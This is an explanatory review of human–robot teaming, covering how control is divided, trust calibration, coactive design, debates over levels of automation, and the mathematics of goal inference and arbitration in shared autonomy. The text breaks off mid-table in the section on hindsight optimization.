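# Shared control, mutual predictability and trust in human–robot teams

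## What a human–robot team needs besides working hardware

In a human–robot team, people and robots pursue a common goal through tasks whose parts depend on one another. Fire brigades send such teams into damaged buildings, and others work in factories and operating theatres. Once engineers have built a robot that can see, move and grasp, three problems remain: who controls what, how people and robots predict each other, and how much trust the robot deserves.

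All three come up in a scenario that Chakraborti, Kambhampati and colleagues describe in *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017). A person and a robot are searching one part of a damaged building, and a heavy object blocks the entrance to a hallway. The robot's software includes an estimate of what its partner can lift, so the robot interrupts its own task to move the object. The two then search separately. The person finds a victim and tells the robot, but doesn't know where to find the medical kit they need. The robot is carrying a kit but can't deliver it because of other commitments, so it leaves the kit in the hallway where it expects the person to pass and tells them it is there.

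A robot can easily put a kit on the floor, but to choose the right place it has to estimate what the person is trying to do, what they do not know, and which way they will walk. Without those estimates, even a robot with a better gripper would have carried the kit past that place. The message also matters because it lets the person find the kit even if the robot guessed the wrong route.

Chakraborti and colleagues argue from cases like this that the challenge of teaming is "primarily cognitive, rather than physical". People in good teams recognise the state of the task and of their teammates, anticipate what the team will do next, and choose actions that help. Each action changes the situation, so they repeat the process. People will expect a robot to do the same. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore propose adding a human mental model to the robot's planner. This model is the robot's representation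 of what the person believes about the robot and the task.

The scenario is hypothetical, so it illustrates the claim but cannot test it. Experience from real disasters supports the claim only in part. Robin Murphy, who had taken robots to 29 disasters, said in Robohub's *An expert on search and rescue robots explains the technologies used* (2021) that human error accounted for 51% of robot failures during disaster deployments, which leaves almost half with other causes. Murphy also said that a robot cannot turn round in a narrow gap, and that dust and water from broken pipes start to behave like mud. At that time, no rescue team anywhere had found a living person with a ground robot. The claim is therefore doubtful if it ranks everything that makes rescue robots hard to use. It is much more plausible if it covers only what teaming adds once the robot can get into the building, and the paper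 does set the hardware problems aside before making it.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued in *How to make automated systems team players* that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because the people make up for machines that do not communicate or cooperate. On that view, some of the 51% that Murphy attributed to human error may be failures of coordination that the robot's design made likely. The percentage alone does not distinguish these from failures caused by careless operators.

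Real rescue teams are also larger than the pair in the hallway. In *Lessons from robot-assisted disaster response deployments by the German Rescue Robotics Center*, Surmann, Daun and colleagues describe exercises in which one firefighter commands the mission and another leads the group of ground robots. Each robot has its own operator and safety officer, and another person maintains the shared picture of the situation. The robots can avoid obstacles and drive to a marked point, but people still outnumber them. Surmann and colleagues observe that research on disaster robots focuses mostly on autonomy and much less on fitting the robots into the response team.

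### Four requirements of joint activity

Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues examined what it would take for automation to fit into a team in a short 2004 paper, *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They began with joint activity among people, in which the parts of the work depend on one another and the participants must coordinate as they act. They found that it has four requirements.

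The participants need an agreement, often unspoken, to work together. Klein and colleagues call this the Basic Compact. Each party commits to putting shared goals ahead of some of its own short-term ones, repairing misunderstandings, and giving notice before dropping out. A robot meets the first of these commitments when it stops its own search to clear a hallway.

They also need mutual predictability, meaning that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan its own. In a second part of the rescue scenario, another robot infers that its partner is about to break open a door, and moves to catch a board that may fall. People must also be able to predict what the robot will do, because a person who does not expect a robot arm overhead may step back into it. Members of skilled teams learn to predict each other through long experience together, while organisations with high staff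 turnover use written procedures instead.

Directability is one teammate's ability to change what another is doing as conditions and priorities change. For instance, the second robot asks its human partner before lending out their team's equipment, and the partner can refuse.

Finally, the team needs common ground, meaning the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that its members share and keep up to date. In the rescue scenario, common ground is missing when both pairs hear of a third area to search and each of the two people assumes that the other will take it. Every sensor is working and everyone has the same message, but the area would go unsearched if a robot did not step in. Klein and colleagues saw a milder version at an army exercise. A critical event appeared on a large shared display, but the brigade commander still telephoned a staff officer to make sure that the officer had seen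 it, because the display could not show who had noticed the event.

The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. Some concern the agreement. A machine must be able to take on its part, negotiate goals when the situation changes, and treat a plan as open to revision. The largest group concerns mutual understanding. A machine must model its partners' intentions, behave predictably, show its status and what it will do next, and interpret others' signals. Airline pilots, for example, have been left wondering what their highly automated flight computers were doing and would do next. Directability is a separate challenge, for which Klein and colleagues suggest policies, or explicit limits on a machine's behaviour that people can change without rewriting its code.

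The remaining challenges concern attention and the time that signalling and monitoring take. A machine that reports everything makes the important reports hard to find. Alarms with fixed thresholds go off too early or too late. An autopilot may compensate for ice on one wing without any visible sign until it nears its limit, and then the crew takes over late and unprepared. In the rescue scenario, the robot does not tell its busy partner about the borrowed equipment. This saves the partner's attention but leaves the two with less common ground, and whether it was the right choice depends on what happens next.

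The requirements can also conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's working style may become harder for the operator to predict, and the operator may then stop adapting to the machine. Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the agreements that people form. At best, they expected it to be like a novice or a young child, literal-minded and poor at anticipating.

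Machines have become far better at conversation since then. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) agree that foundation models, the large neural networks behind current AI assistants, make collaboration easier to start. They add that fluent interaction does not by itself establish shared understanding or appropriate delegation. They mostly discuss software assistants, but the point also applies to robots, since a robot can explain its actions fluently and still go to the wrong place.

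### Five ways to divide control

Directability leaves open how much of the work the person directs. The heavy object in the hallway can serve for all the usual arrangements.

In teleoperation, a person watches the robot's camera feed and controls every movement of its arm with a joystick. In supervisory control, the person marks an object and where it should go. The robot plans the grip, lift and route, while the person monitors it and can set a new goal. The engineers Ferrell and Sheridan introduced supervisory control for remote robots in 1967. It is suited to places where a long signal delay makes a joystick impractical.

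In traded control, the person and the robot take turns. The robot drives up to the object by itself, the person uses the joystick to find a grip, and the robot then carries the object away. In shared control, both act at once. The person pushes the joystick towards the object while the robot's software steers the movement towards an edge that the gripper can hold. The resulting motion can differ from what either would have produced alone. The rule that combines the two inputs, or decides which prevails, is called arbitration. Under full autonomy, the robot detects the obstacle, decides that it needs to be moved, and moves it without a command.

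In the rescue scenario, the robot moves the object fully autonomously to help its partner. Handing the robot a whole task does not remove the need to coordinate, and may increase it, because the person no longer sees the decision being made.

Authors define these terms differently. Sheridan conceded, in a passage quoted by *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* (2021), that "teleoperation" usually means direct and continuous control but can also cover supervised robots. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) treats "shared control" and "shared autonomy" as synonyms and reports that engineers once counted shared and traded control as kinds of supervisory control. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) uses a narrower definition of shared control, in which person and robot must act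 together in one continuous cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under ideal circumstances. This definition excludes systems that only sound a warning.

Abbink and colleagues also offer guidance on choosing between traded and shared control. Traded control works when the person has enough time to get back into the task before acting, and it leaves them free to do something else in the meantime. It works badly when the robot's limits change with the situation, because nobody can then say in advance when the handover should come. Shared control keeps the person involved throughout, and its supporters hope this avoids the late and confused takeovers familiar from aviation. Abbink and colleagues admit that there is no solid evidence for this yet. Researchers, themselves included, had mostly compared shared control with manual control, which doesn't test whether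 it avoids those takeovers. They call full autonomy in every situation a myth, but say it works where engineers can predict the surroundings and tolerate the failures, as on a conveyor belt.

A team can change how it shares control during a mission. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that a rescue team agree beforehand when to switch. For example, the robot might search a building autonomously, but it should pass the decision to a person if it has to choose between watching that building and helping a civilian leave. They tie the switch to trust. When people do not trust the robot enough for the situation, the team can try to raise their trust, or people can take more control so that less trust is needed.

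### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For robots, this roughly means a person's willingness to rely on the robot when its failure would have consequences. Reliance is the act of letting the robot do the job. An operator may trust a robot without relying on it, for example when setting it up takes longer than doing the job by hand. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so counting how often people use a robot is not enough to measure their trust.

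Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a robot for a task matches the robot's ability to do it. Overtrust, or trust that exceeds the robot's ability, leads to misuse, in which people rely on the robot where it fails. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when paper mill workers rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

In a made-up example, a team has to clear ten light and ten heavy objects. The robot succeeds with 90% of the light objects and 60% of the heavy ones, while the person succeeds with 75% of each. The table gives the expected number of successes.

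| The person relies on the robot for | Light | Heavy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| everything | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| nothing | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| light objects only | 9 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| heavy objects only | 7.5 | 6 | 13.5 |

The robot's average is 75%, the same as the person's, so a person can rate the robot accurately overall and still gain nothing from that knowledge. To benefit, the person has to know which objects the robot handles well. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that tracks a machine's separate functions instead of the machine as a whole. They use temporal specificity for trust that follows changes in ability over time. Suppose dust on the camera cuts the robot's success with light objects to 60%. A person who keeps relying on it for those objects now ends up with 13.5 successes, fewer than if they did everything by hand.

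More trust is therefore not always better, and Mirsky and colleagues likewise say that design should aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. Appropriate reliance also depends on control. A person can get the best result in the table only if they can take over for the heavy objects, and only if the handover causes few failures. Each light object that goes to the robot adds 0.15 expected successes, and a clumsy handover could easily reduce expected successes by more than that.

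Learning what the robot does well takes time. If a person watches it try to lift ten heavy objects and ten light ones, then about one time in twelve it will by chance do at least as well on the heavy ones, even though it is worse at lifting them, and the person will draw the wrong conclusion. Lee and See point out that trust can also rest on how the machine works and what its designers meant it to do. An operator who knows that the gripper's motor is weak doesn't have to watch twenty lifts to learn which objects to handle personally.

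### What each kind of evidence can answer

The table's arithmetic assumes that the person knows the success rates and acts on them. Much of the research on human–robot teams examines what happens when such assumptions fail, and different methods reveal different failures.

Researchers can use conceptual argument to work out what people commit themselves to when they use a word such as "teammate" or "trust", and whether a set of requirements is consistent. They cannot use it to find out how often real teams meet those requirements. With mathematical models, they can work out what follows if people and robots behave as the equations assume. They can then use simulations to vary those assumptions over many more partners and situations than they could test in a laboratory. However, the simulated partners are programs, and their responses do not prove how a tired firefighter would respond.

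Laboratory experiments with real people can show whether a change in the robot causes a change in their behaviour, but many are small. Hagenow and colleagues examined 195 papers on shared control from 2020 to 2024. Forty-one had fewer than two participants, usually because they included no formal user study, and the median among the rest was 10. Studies this small can detect a large effect of a new controller on task time, but they provide little information about how people differ.

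In workplace studies, researchers observe a team over weeks of ordinary work, with deadlines and colleagues around, but they can seldom isolate one cause. Accident investigators reconstruct how a particular failure unfolded, often in more detail than any experiment records. Because they begin with the failure, they cannot show how often the same arrangement had worked.

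## Arguments about whether a robot can be a teammate

Klein and colleagues wanted automation to become a "team player", although they expected it to remain a poor one. Other researchers think this aim is mistaken and that engineers who pursue it build worse machines. Both sides argue mostly from concepts and examples, so much of their disagreement depends on what they mean by "teammate".

### The case against

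In 2007 Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, Stanford University researchers who studied how people respond to computers, compared robots with the requirements for a good teammate identified in research on human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so robots may prove untrustworthy, and people will reject them from their teams.

A mental model in this sense is a teammate's working picture of the task and of the other members. Programmers have tried to give robots such models. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed a planner that contains a model of what the human partner believes, and *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, by Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, describes software that gives robots shared mental models to improve team performance. Whether such software is "humanlike" depends largely on how the word is defined, but researchers can measure whether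 it helps people and robots coordinate.

A robot's lack of goals of its own raises a different kind of problem. In the agreement that Klein and colleagues describe, each party puts shared goals ahead of some of its own, and it is hard to see what that means for a machine that has none to give up. For a task like clearing a hallway, such a machine is arguably more dependable than a person, because nothing tempts it away from the task. That helps less with giving notice before dropping out, since the robot would have to recognise both that it is about to fail and that somebody is counting on it.

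Nass's earlier work showed how readily people accept a machine as a teammate. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon told some subjects that they and a computer were interdependent. These subjects saw the computer as more similar to themselves, rated its information more highly and conformed to it more. Subjects who shared only a team identity with the computer showed none of these effects. Being told they were interdependent changed how people behaved, but did not make the computer any better at teamwork. Conforming to a machine is useful only when the machine is right, so telling people this could also produce overtrust.

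Charles Billings and David Woods claimed more generally that people and machines will always differ in their competence at coordinating. If so, better software can narrow the difference but not remove it, and designers should expect people to do most of the noticing and repairing of misunderstandings. The "always" is doubtful, because today's failures cannot establish that the difference is permanent. Some of the differences also favour the machine, since a robot can report its position to everyone all day without tiring. Whether or not the difference is permanent, designers only need to know which kinds of coordination their own robot handles badly.

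In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from the book *Human-Centered AI*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman accepts that people respond socially to machines but doesn't think designers should therefore build social machines. Shneiderman quotes Groom and Nass, who wrote that "robots fail as teammates." People who hear a robot described as a teammate expect it to fill a human role, and they react badly when it doesn't.

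Shneiderman also argues that the word "teammate" blurs responsibility. Computers are never liable or accountable, while the people who fly armed drones from a base in Nevada answer for what they do. The US Air Force stopped calling these aircraft "unmanned" and began calling them "remotely piloted" to make this clear.

The metaphor can also lead engineers to copy human abilities when a machine could do something better. Shneiderman's example is a rescue robot that sent operators text descriptions of its video images, when a photograph would have given them more information sooner. Shneiderman argues that engineers should aim instead for a powerful tool under human control, which he calls a "tele-bot". NASA's Mars rovers, for example, detect and avoid obstacles by themselves, while dozens of operators on Earth control their various systems. Shneiderman accepts that users may call such machines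 teammates, but objects to designers starting from the metaphor.

The argument about responsibility is sound, but it gives little guidance on design. A manufacturer or a fire chief can remain fully answerable for a robot that announces its next move and offers help, and naming someone as the controller does not give that person the time and information to control the robot. The argument about imitation matters more in practice, though it depends on who receives the message. An operator at a console can take in a photograph at a glance, but the person searching for victims in the rescue scenario is looking elsewhere, so a few words about a medical kit in the hallway are more useful to them than a video feed.

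### Coactive design

In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) ask what each party to a joint activity needs from the other, and set aside whether the robot resembles a person. They call the relationships that meet those needs interdependence.

Interdependence is hard when one party cannot do its part alone. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with anything heavier. In soft interdependence, the robot could manage by itself, but the team does better if somebody warns it of an obstacle or mentions that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft interdependence, but they do not report a test of this.

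Meeting one need can create another. A blind person who relies on a guide dog to find a safe path must then be able to tell the dog where to go. Robot designers face the same chain of needs, and Johnson and colleagues give them three requirements to check at each step: observability, predictability and directability.

Observability means that each party can perceive and interpret the relevant parts of the other's status, and of what the other knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. Observability helps to maintain common ground. Predictability and directability come from Klein and colleagues' list, and directability here covers suggestions and warnings as well as commands. All three apply in both directions, so a robot may also direct a person, for instance with a warning. Johnson and colleagues want designers to provide enough of each and no more, because too much information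 can be as harmful as too little.

To work out what is enough, the designer breaks the task into steps and fills in a colour-coded table. Suppose a one-armed rescue robot has to get through a closed door while its operator watches from outside the building. In the robot's column, green means it can do the step, yellow means it is not fully reliable, orange means it has some of the necessary capacity but not enough, and red means it has none. In the operator's column, green means the operator's help may save time, yellow means it improves reliability, orange means it is indispensable, and red means the operator cannot help.

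| Step | Robot performs | Operator supports | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the handle | Yellow: misses some in dust | Yellow: can recognise it on camera | The robot asks when unsure, shows the image and accepts a click on the handle |
| Place the gripper | Yellow: sometimes off target | Yellow: can correct the position | A preview of the arm's movement that the operator can adjust |
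| Check the grip | Red: has no suitable sensor | Orange: must judge by eye | A view of the gripper from the side, and a pause until the operator approves |
| Pull the door open | Orange: too weak for heavy doors | Red: cannot pull from outside | A stronger arm, or a person at the door |
| Drive through | Green | Green: may know a quicker route | A map of the planned route that the operator can change |

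The right-hand column follows from the other two. To help find the handle, the operator has to see what the camera sees (observability), and the operator's answer has to change where the arm goes (directability). The robot also has to ask for help when the operator expects it to, or the operator will have to watch the video continuously.

No interface can fix the problem with heavy doors. If a firefighter is standing at the door, though, that red cell turns orange, and the firefighter now needs to know where the robot will move once the door opens. A complete table would also cover the reverse arrangement, in which the operator moves the arm by joystick and the robot helps, perhaps by marking positions the arm cannot reach.

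Johnson and colleagues used tables of this kind in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Twenty-six teams operated a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. In one task the robot had to pick up a hose. Their team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it, but this failed repeatedly. The robot could not check its own grip, and the operator had no chance to check it either. The programmers then let the operator go through the script step by step, and when that was not enough, they let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. During the five competition runs of this task, 8 of the 50 scripts still failed, but the team recovered each time.

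In the same runs, the operator gave 99% of arm commands by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. The other 1% set the robot's joints directly, and without that option the team would have failed three of the five runs.

The team won the competition with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. This is limited support for the method, because the teams also differed in their operators, programmers and walking software. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their method. The failed scripts are more informative, because specific missing requirements caused them to fail.

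### The dispute over levels of automation

Many engineers use a single number to describe how work is divided between person and machine. The usual scale goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 study of underwater robots. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

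Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argue that a single level of autonomy hides the important difference between a machine's ability to do the work and its freedom to act. They describe a machine at level 6 that can list the options, choose one, act on it and report back, but only when a person tells it to. The scale puts this machine in the middle, although it is fully able to do the work and has no freedom to act on its own.

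Even the order of the levels is doubtful. A machine that only lists options ranks below one that chooses, but a machine that filters the list may have more influence over the outcome if the person has no other way to learn the options. Sheridan and Verplank also wrote their scale for a single step in a decision, and later researchers applied it to whole activities. Sheridan was surprised by how seriously people took the scale.

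The main problem for a designer is that a level gives little guidance. Letting the computer choose an action without being asked raises its level, but it also removes an opportunity for the person to direct the computer and may hide the options it rejected. In the door example, engineers can learn from "level 5" that the robot must get approval before it pulls, but not that the operator needs a side view of the gripper to give that approval sensibly. A level also does not identify who is responsible for the outcome, a criticism made in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

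Defenders of the scales answer that the amount of automation predicts how people will perform, which designers need to know. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a pattern found in a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies). With more automation, people perform better and have less work while the machine functions as intended, but they perform worse when it fails. The pattern is called the "lumberjack effect" because taller trees fall harder. Endsley, in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, treats the level of automation as one design choice among several, along with which functions to automate and when. The level for a given task can change as needs change.

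In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that levels-of-automation scales predict much in complex workplaces and suggest it may be time to drop them. They had reported only weak evidence of the lumberjack effect among qualified operators in realistic simulations. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test because it had too little statistical power and poor measures.

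The two sides disagree partly because their work serves different purposes. Engineers can use an interdependence table to work out what an operator needs in order to catch a bad grip. Research on the lumberjack effect addresses problems the table doesn't cover, such as how alert that operator will be after approving two hundred good grips. An engineering team could use both. The two sides do disagree about whether the effect holds for experts in realistic work, and only better experiments will resolve that.

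### Keeping understanding up to date

The interdependence table describes a team at one moment, but its colours can change during a mission. Dana Kulić and colleagues addressed this problem in *Nature Electronics* in August 2026. According to a summary by CSIRO (2026), the Australian science agency where several of them work, a capable person and a capable robot can still form a poor team when they are wrong about what the other can do, what is going on around them or who should act next.

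Kulić and colleagues call the understanding that prevents this "alignment", which is largely the same as common ground. They argue that a team has to keep renewing it, because a robot's abilities vary with its surroundings and people differ in expertise and priorities. For example, an operator who has watched the robot find every handle in clear air needs to learn that it misses some when dust fills the corridor.

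More communication does not always help, because the right information has to reach the right teammate at a useful time and in a useful form, without distracting them or adding needless work. Kulić and colleagues also say that researchers need better ways to measure alignment and to determine how much of it a task requires. The lack of an independent measure is a serious gap in the argument, because it lets anyone blame poor alignment for almost any failure after the event.

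### Which disagreements change the design

Some of the disagreement is only about words. The humanoid in the DARPA competition could carry out a script by itself, and its operator could step in at any point. Johnson and colleagues call that teamwork, while Shneiderman would probably call the same robot, with the same code, a tele-bot. Critics and defenders also agree that people should be able to redirect the machine.

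Coactive design and Shneiderman's approach differ on how much initiative a robot should take. In the rescue scenario, the robot interrupts its own task to clear the hallway without a command. Coactive design allows such help if the partner can anticipate it and stop it. A designer who follows Shneiderman would more naturally have the robot wait for its operator, which prevents unwanted help but causes delays whenever the operator is busy.

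The two sides also differ in practice on how much information the system should give people. Shneiderman recommends "information-abundant displays" and points to financial traders, who arrange many windows of data on their screens. Johnson, Kulić and their colleagues want the system to provide only what the task requires. To select information for its partner, a robot needs some model of what that person already knows, and it will sometimes leave out something the person needs. Showing everything works only if the partner has time to look through it. Selected information suits a searcher on foot and a full display suits an operator at a desk, so neither design is right for every member of a rescue team.

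Coactive design also assumes that there is a joint activity to support. *M.I.L.E* (2026), a workshop at the robotics conference IEEE RO-MAN, questions this assumption because people and robots may only partly agree on the goal. A table of who can help with which step offers little guidance when the firefighter wants the door open and the robot has been instructed to keep it shut.

Conceptual argument can reveal a missing requirement, as it does for the grip on the door handle, but it cannot show how often the omission will matter or how hard it will be to fix. It also cannot settle the prediction by Groom and Nass that people will reject robots from their teams, because that depends on how workers see the robots beside them. Whether a robot should wait to be asked or help unasked depends on how often it guesses right, how much time a right guess saves and how much damage a wrong one does.

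## Mathematical models of sharing control

Engineers have written equations to describe the trade-off between useful help and wrong guesses, mostly for systems in which a person steers a robot and software adjusts the steering.

Suppose a person uses a joystick to steer a robot arm mounted on their wheelchair, and a red cup and a blue cup stand on the table. Many times a second, a typical shared controller reads the joystick, infers which cup the person wants, computes how it would move the arm to that cup, and arbitrates between the person's command and its own.

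Hagenow and colleagues trace the scheme to work on space robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s, where a computer observed the operator's inputs, inferred the task and acted on it. No robot of the time was reliable enough to work alone. The term "shared autonomy" appeared nearly twenty years later, in projects such as the German space robot ROTEX, which used its own sensors to control small tasks like turning a shaft.

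Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 recent papers from two robotics journals and one large conference. Their search found 405, but they dropped workshop papers, surveys and papers that mentioned shared control without building it. In 111 of the 195, the main aim was to improve the person's input, as in the cup example. Forty-nine concerned assistive robots and only three concerned emergency response. The search left out specialist conferences on surgery and human–robot interaction, so these counts describe general robotics better than the whole field.

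### Inferring the goal from a movement

People usually take a slightly inefficient path to a cup. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, express this tendency as a formula. They apply it to a person watching a robot, but the same algebra works for a robot watching a person.

Each path has a cost, such as its length. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that a path's probability is proportional to exp(−cost), so each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely. Researchers call a person who behaves like this noisily rational. Bayes' rule then relates the probability of each goal to the movement so far:

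P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". P(goal), the prior, is the probability that the robot gave the goal before the person moved. P(path so far | goal) is the share of all paths to that goal that begin with the observed movement, with each path weighted by exp(−cost). Because costs add up along a path, this share equals

exp(−cost so far) × [sum of exp(−remaining cost) over all ways to finish] / [sum of exp(−total cost) over all complete paths]

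An arm can finish its movement in infinitely many ways, and a controller has no time to add them all up. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, found a shortcut that works when a quadratic function approximates the cost well. The controller can then replace each sum with the term for the cheapest path:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(−cost so far − best remaining cost) / exp(−best total cost) × P(goal)

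The best remaining cost is measured from the arm's current position, and the best total cost from its starting position. In the cup example, suppose the person's motion so far has a cost of 2 units and the robot initially assigns both cups equal probability.

| | Red cup | Blue cup |
|---|---|---|
| Cost so far | 2 | 2 |
| Best remaining cost | 3 | 5 |
| Best total cost | 4 | 4 |
| Detour (so far + remaining − best total) | 1 | 3 |
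| exp(−detour) | 0.368 | 0.050 |
| Probability | 88% | 12% |

The formula thus compares detours. The person has gone 1 unit out of their way if they are reaching for the red cup, and 3 if they are reaching for the blue one. Dividing by the best total cost keeps the formula from favouring the nearer cup. If the blue cup stood further away and its best total were 6, the detour to it would also be 1, and the robot would have no reason to prefer either cup. The result also depends on the prior. If this person usually takes the blue cup nine times out of ten, the same movement gives the red cup a probability of only 45%.

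The 88% also depends on an assumption about how efficiently people move. Many systems multiply the cost by a number β, which *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) calls a rationality index. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and at large β they almost always choose the best action. For the same joystick movement in the example, the robot's confidence in the red cup is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 0.5, 88% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 2.

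Engineers can fit such a model to data. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes a system that still uses noisy rationality, with a cost function based on the direction and size of each input. Its designers calibrated the model on 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. The resulting settings may not suit somebody with a tremor, or an operator watching delayed video. Dragan and Srinivasa noticed that some users steered a robot arm straight to the goal while others moved it along one dimension at a time. A controller that is designed for straight paths will wrongly count the second kind of movement as evidence against the right cup.

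In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) criticise noisy rationality for treating every path as a separate option. Suppose a program lists three nearly identical paths to the left of a vase and one to the right, all equally good. Noisy rationality predicts that people will go left 75% of the time, because the program listed more paths on that side. Their alternative model accounts for similarity between paths, so nearly identical ones don't each count as a full separate option. It explained people's behaviour better in a user study and made inference more accurate in toy problems where the right answer was known.

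A better model of movement does not help if the person's real goal is missing from the list. The formula divides all the probability among the goals on the list, so if the person is reaching for a spoon that the camera missed, the robot may still assign an 88% probability to the red cup.

### Blending two commands

Once the robot has chosen a goal, it plans its own movement. Common planners search at random, so they produce a different path each time the same task is repeated. Dragan and Srinivasa prefer planners that optimise the path, because a person can get used to help that always comes the same way.

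The simplest form of arbitration is a weighted average, known as linear blending or policy blending:

u = (1 − α)·u_human + α·u_robot

Here u_human is the velocity that the person commands, u_robot is the velocity that the robot would choose, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the person has full control, and at 1 the robot does. If the person commands the arm to move forward at 10 cm per second and the robot would choose 8 forward and 6 to the right, α = 0.5 gives 9 forward and 3 to the right.

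Dragan and Srinivasa argue that many earlier kinds of assistance fit this formula and differ only in how they set α. They propose that α should depend on how good the robot's prediction is. A timid controller keeps α small even when the robot is confident in its prediction, while an aggressive one makes α large even at low confidence. They add in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is. Their users preferred timid help when the robot had guessed wrong, but this preference is hard to turn into a rule because a robot can seldom detect its own wrong guesses.

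Disagreement between the person and the robot is one clue to how much the robot should help. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, lower α, and so reduce the robot's help, as the person's target and the robot's move apart. This makes sense if the robot is usually the one mistaken. But if the person has misjudged a distance on the camera image, the robot helps less when they need it most.

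Strong help can also distort the data the robot uses for its next guess at the person's goal. When the arm drifts towards the wrong cup, the person pushes hard against it, and the joystick data then reflect that resistance as well as the person's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa warn that a robot will learn the user's habits incorrectly from such data.

In *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015), Pete Trautman identified a more basic flaw: the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. Suppose a vase fills the space from 5 cm left of centre to 5 cm right of it. The person steers the arm to pass 10 cm to the left, and the robot plans to pass 10 cm to the right. At α = 0.5 the arm hits the vase. Even an arm with no width would hit it at any α between 0.25 and 0.75. Below that range the person gets little help, and above it the robot overrides a safe choice.

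Trautman's alternative keeps several possible paths for each party and searches for the combination that scores best on safety, efficiency and agreement. In the vase example, suppose the robot rates the right-hand path at 0.6 and the left-hand path at 0.4, and that a path on the opposite side from the person's keeps only 14% of its score. The right-hand path then drops to 0.08 while the left-hand path stays at 0.4, so the robot helps the person go left. Trautman proves that this method reduces to linear blending when each party has only one good path, and that blending is generally inferior when they have several.

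The proof defines "inferior" by the score that Trautman's own method maximises, and Trautman notes that no experiments were done. The proof therefore doesn't show that people would be faster or happier with the alternative. No experiment is needed to show the collision, though, because it follows from simple arithmetic. Blending was still the second most common approach in Hagenow and colleagues' sample, used in 32 of the 195 papers. It is easy to program and works well when the two commands are close together.

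Trautman also objects that many blending controllers use the same evidence twice, once when they infer the person's goal and again when they average in the person's command. An engineer could compensate by giving the command less weight, but has no principled way to determine how much less.

### Acting before the goal is clear

A controller that predicts one goal and then blends its commands with the user's must either commit to a goal early or wait to help until it is confident. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, avoid this choice by looking for actions that are useful whichever goal is right.

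They describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, how likely each action is to lead to each new state, and the penalty for each action. In a partially observable one, part of the state is hidden, in this case the person's goal. The robot therefore keeps a probability for each goal and updates it as the person moves. A full solution would give the best action for every possible set of probabilities, taking into account what the robot might learn later, but there are far too many possibilities to compute this while someone is using a joystick. Trautman complained that earlier controllers of this type had to restrict the robot's options severely, in one case to nine directions.

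Hindsight optimization replaces the full problem with an easier one. For each goal, the robot works out what an action would cost in total if it knew the goal from the next moment on. It then averages these totals using its current probabilities and picks the action with the lowest average:

best action = the one that minimises Σ P(goal) × cost(action, goal)

The table applies this to the cups, with made-up costs in seconds. Each row is something the robot could do in the next half-second.

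| Action | If red | If blue | Average at 50% red | Average at 88% red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veer towards red | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.12 |
| Veer towards blue | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.88 |
| Go straight between them | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Wait | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Ask which cup | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

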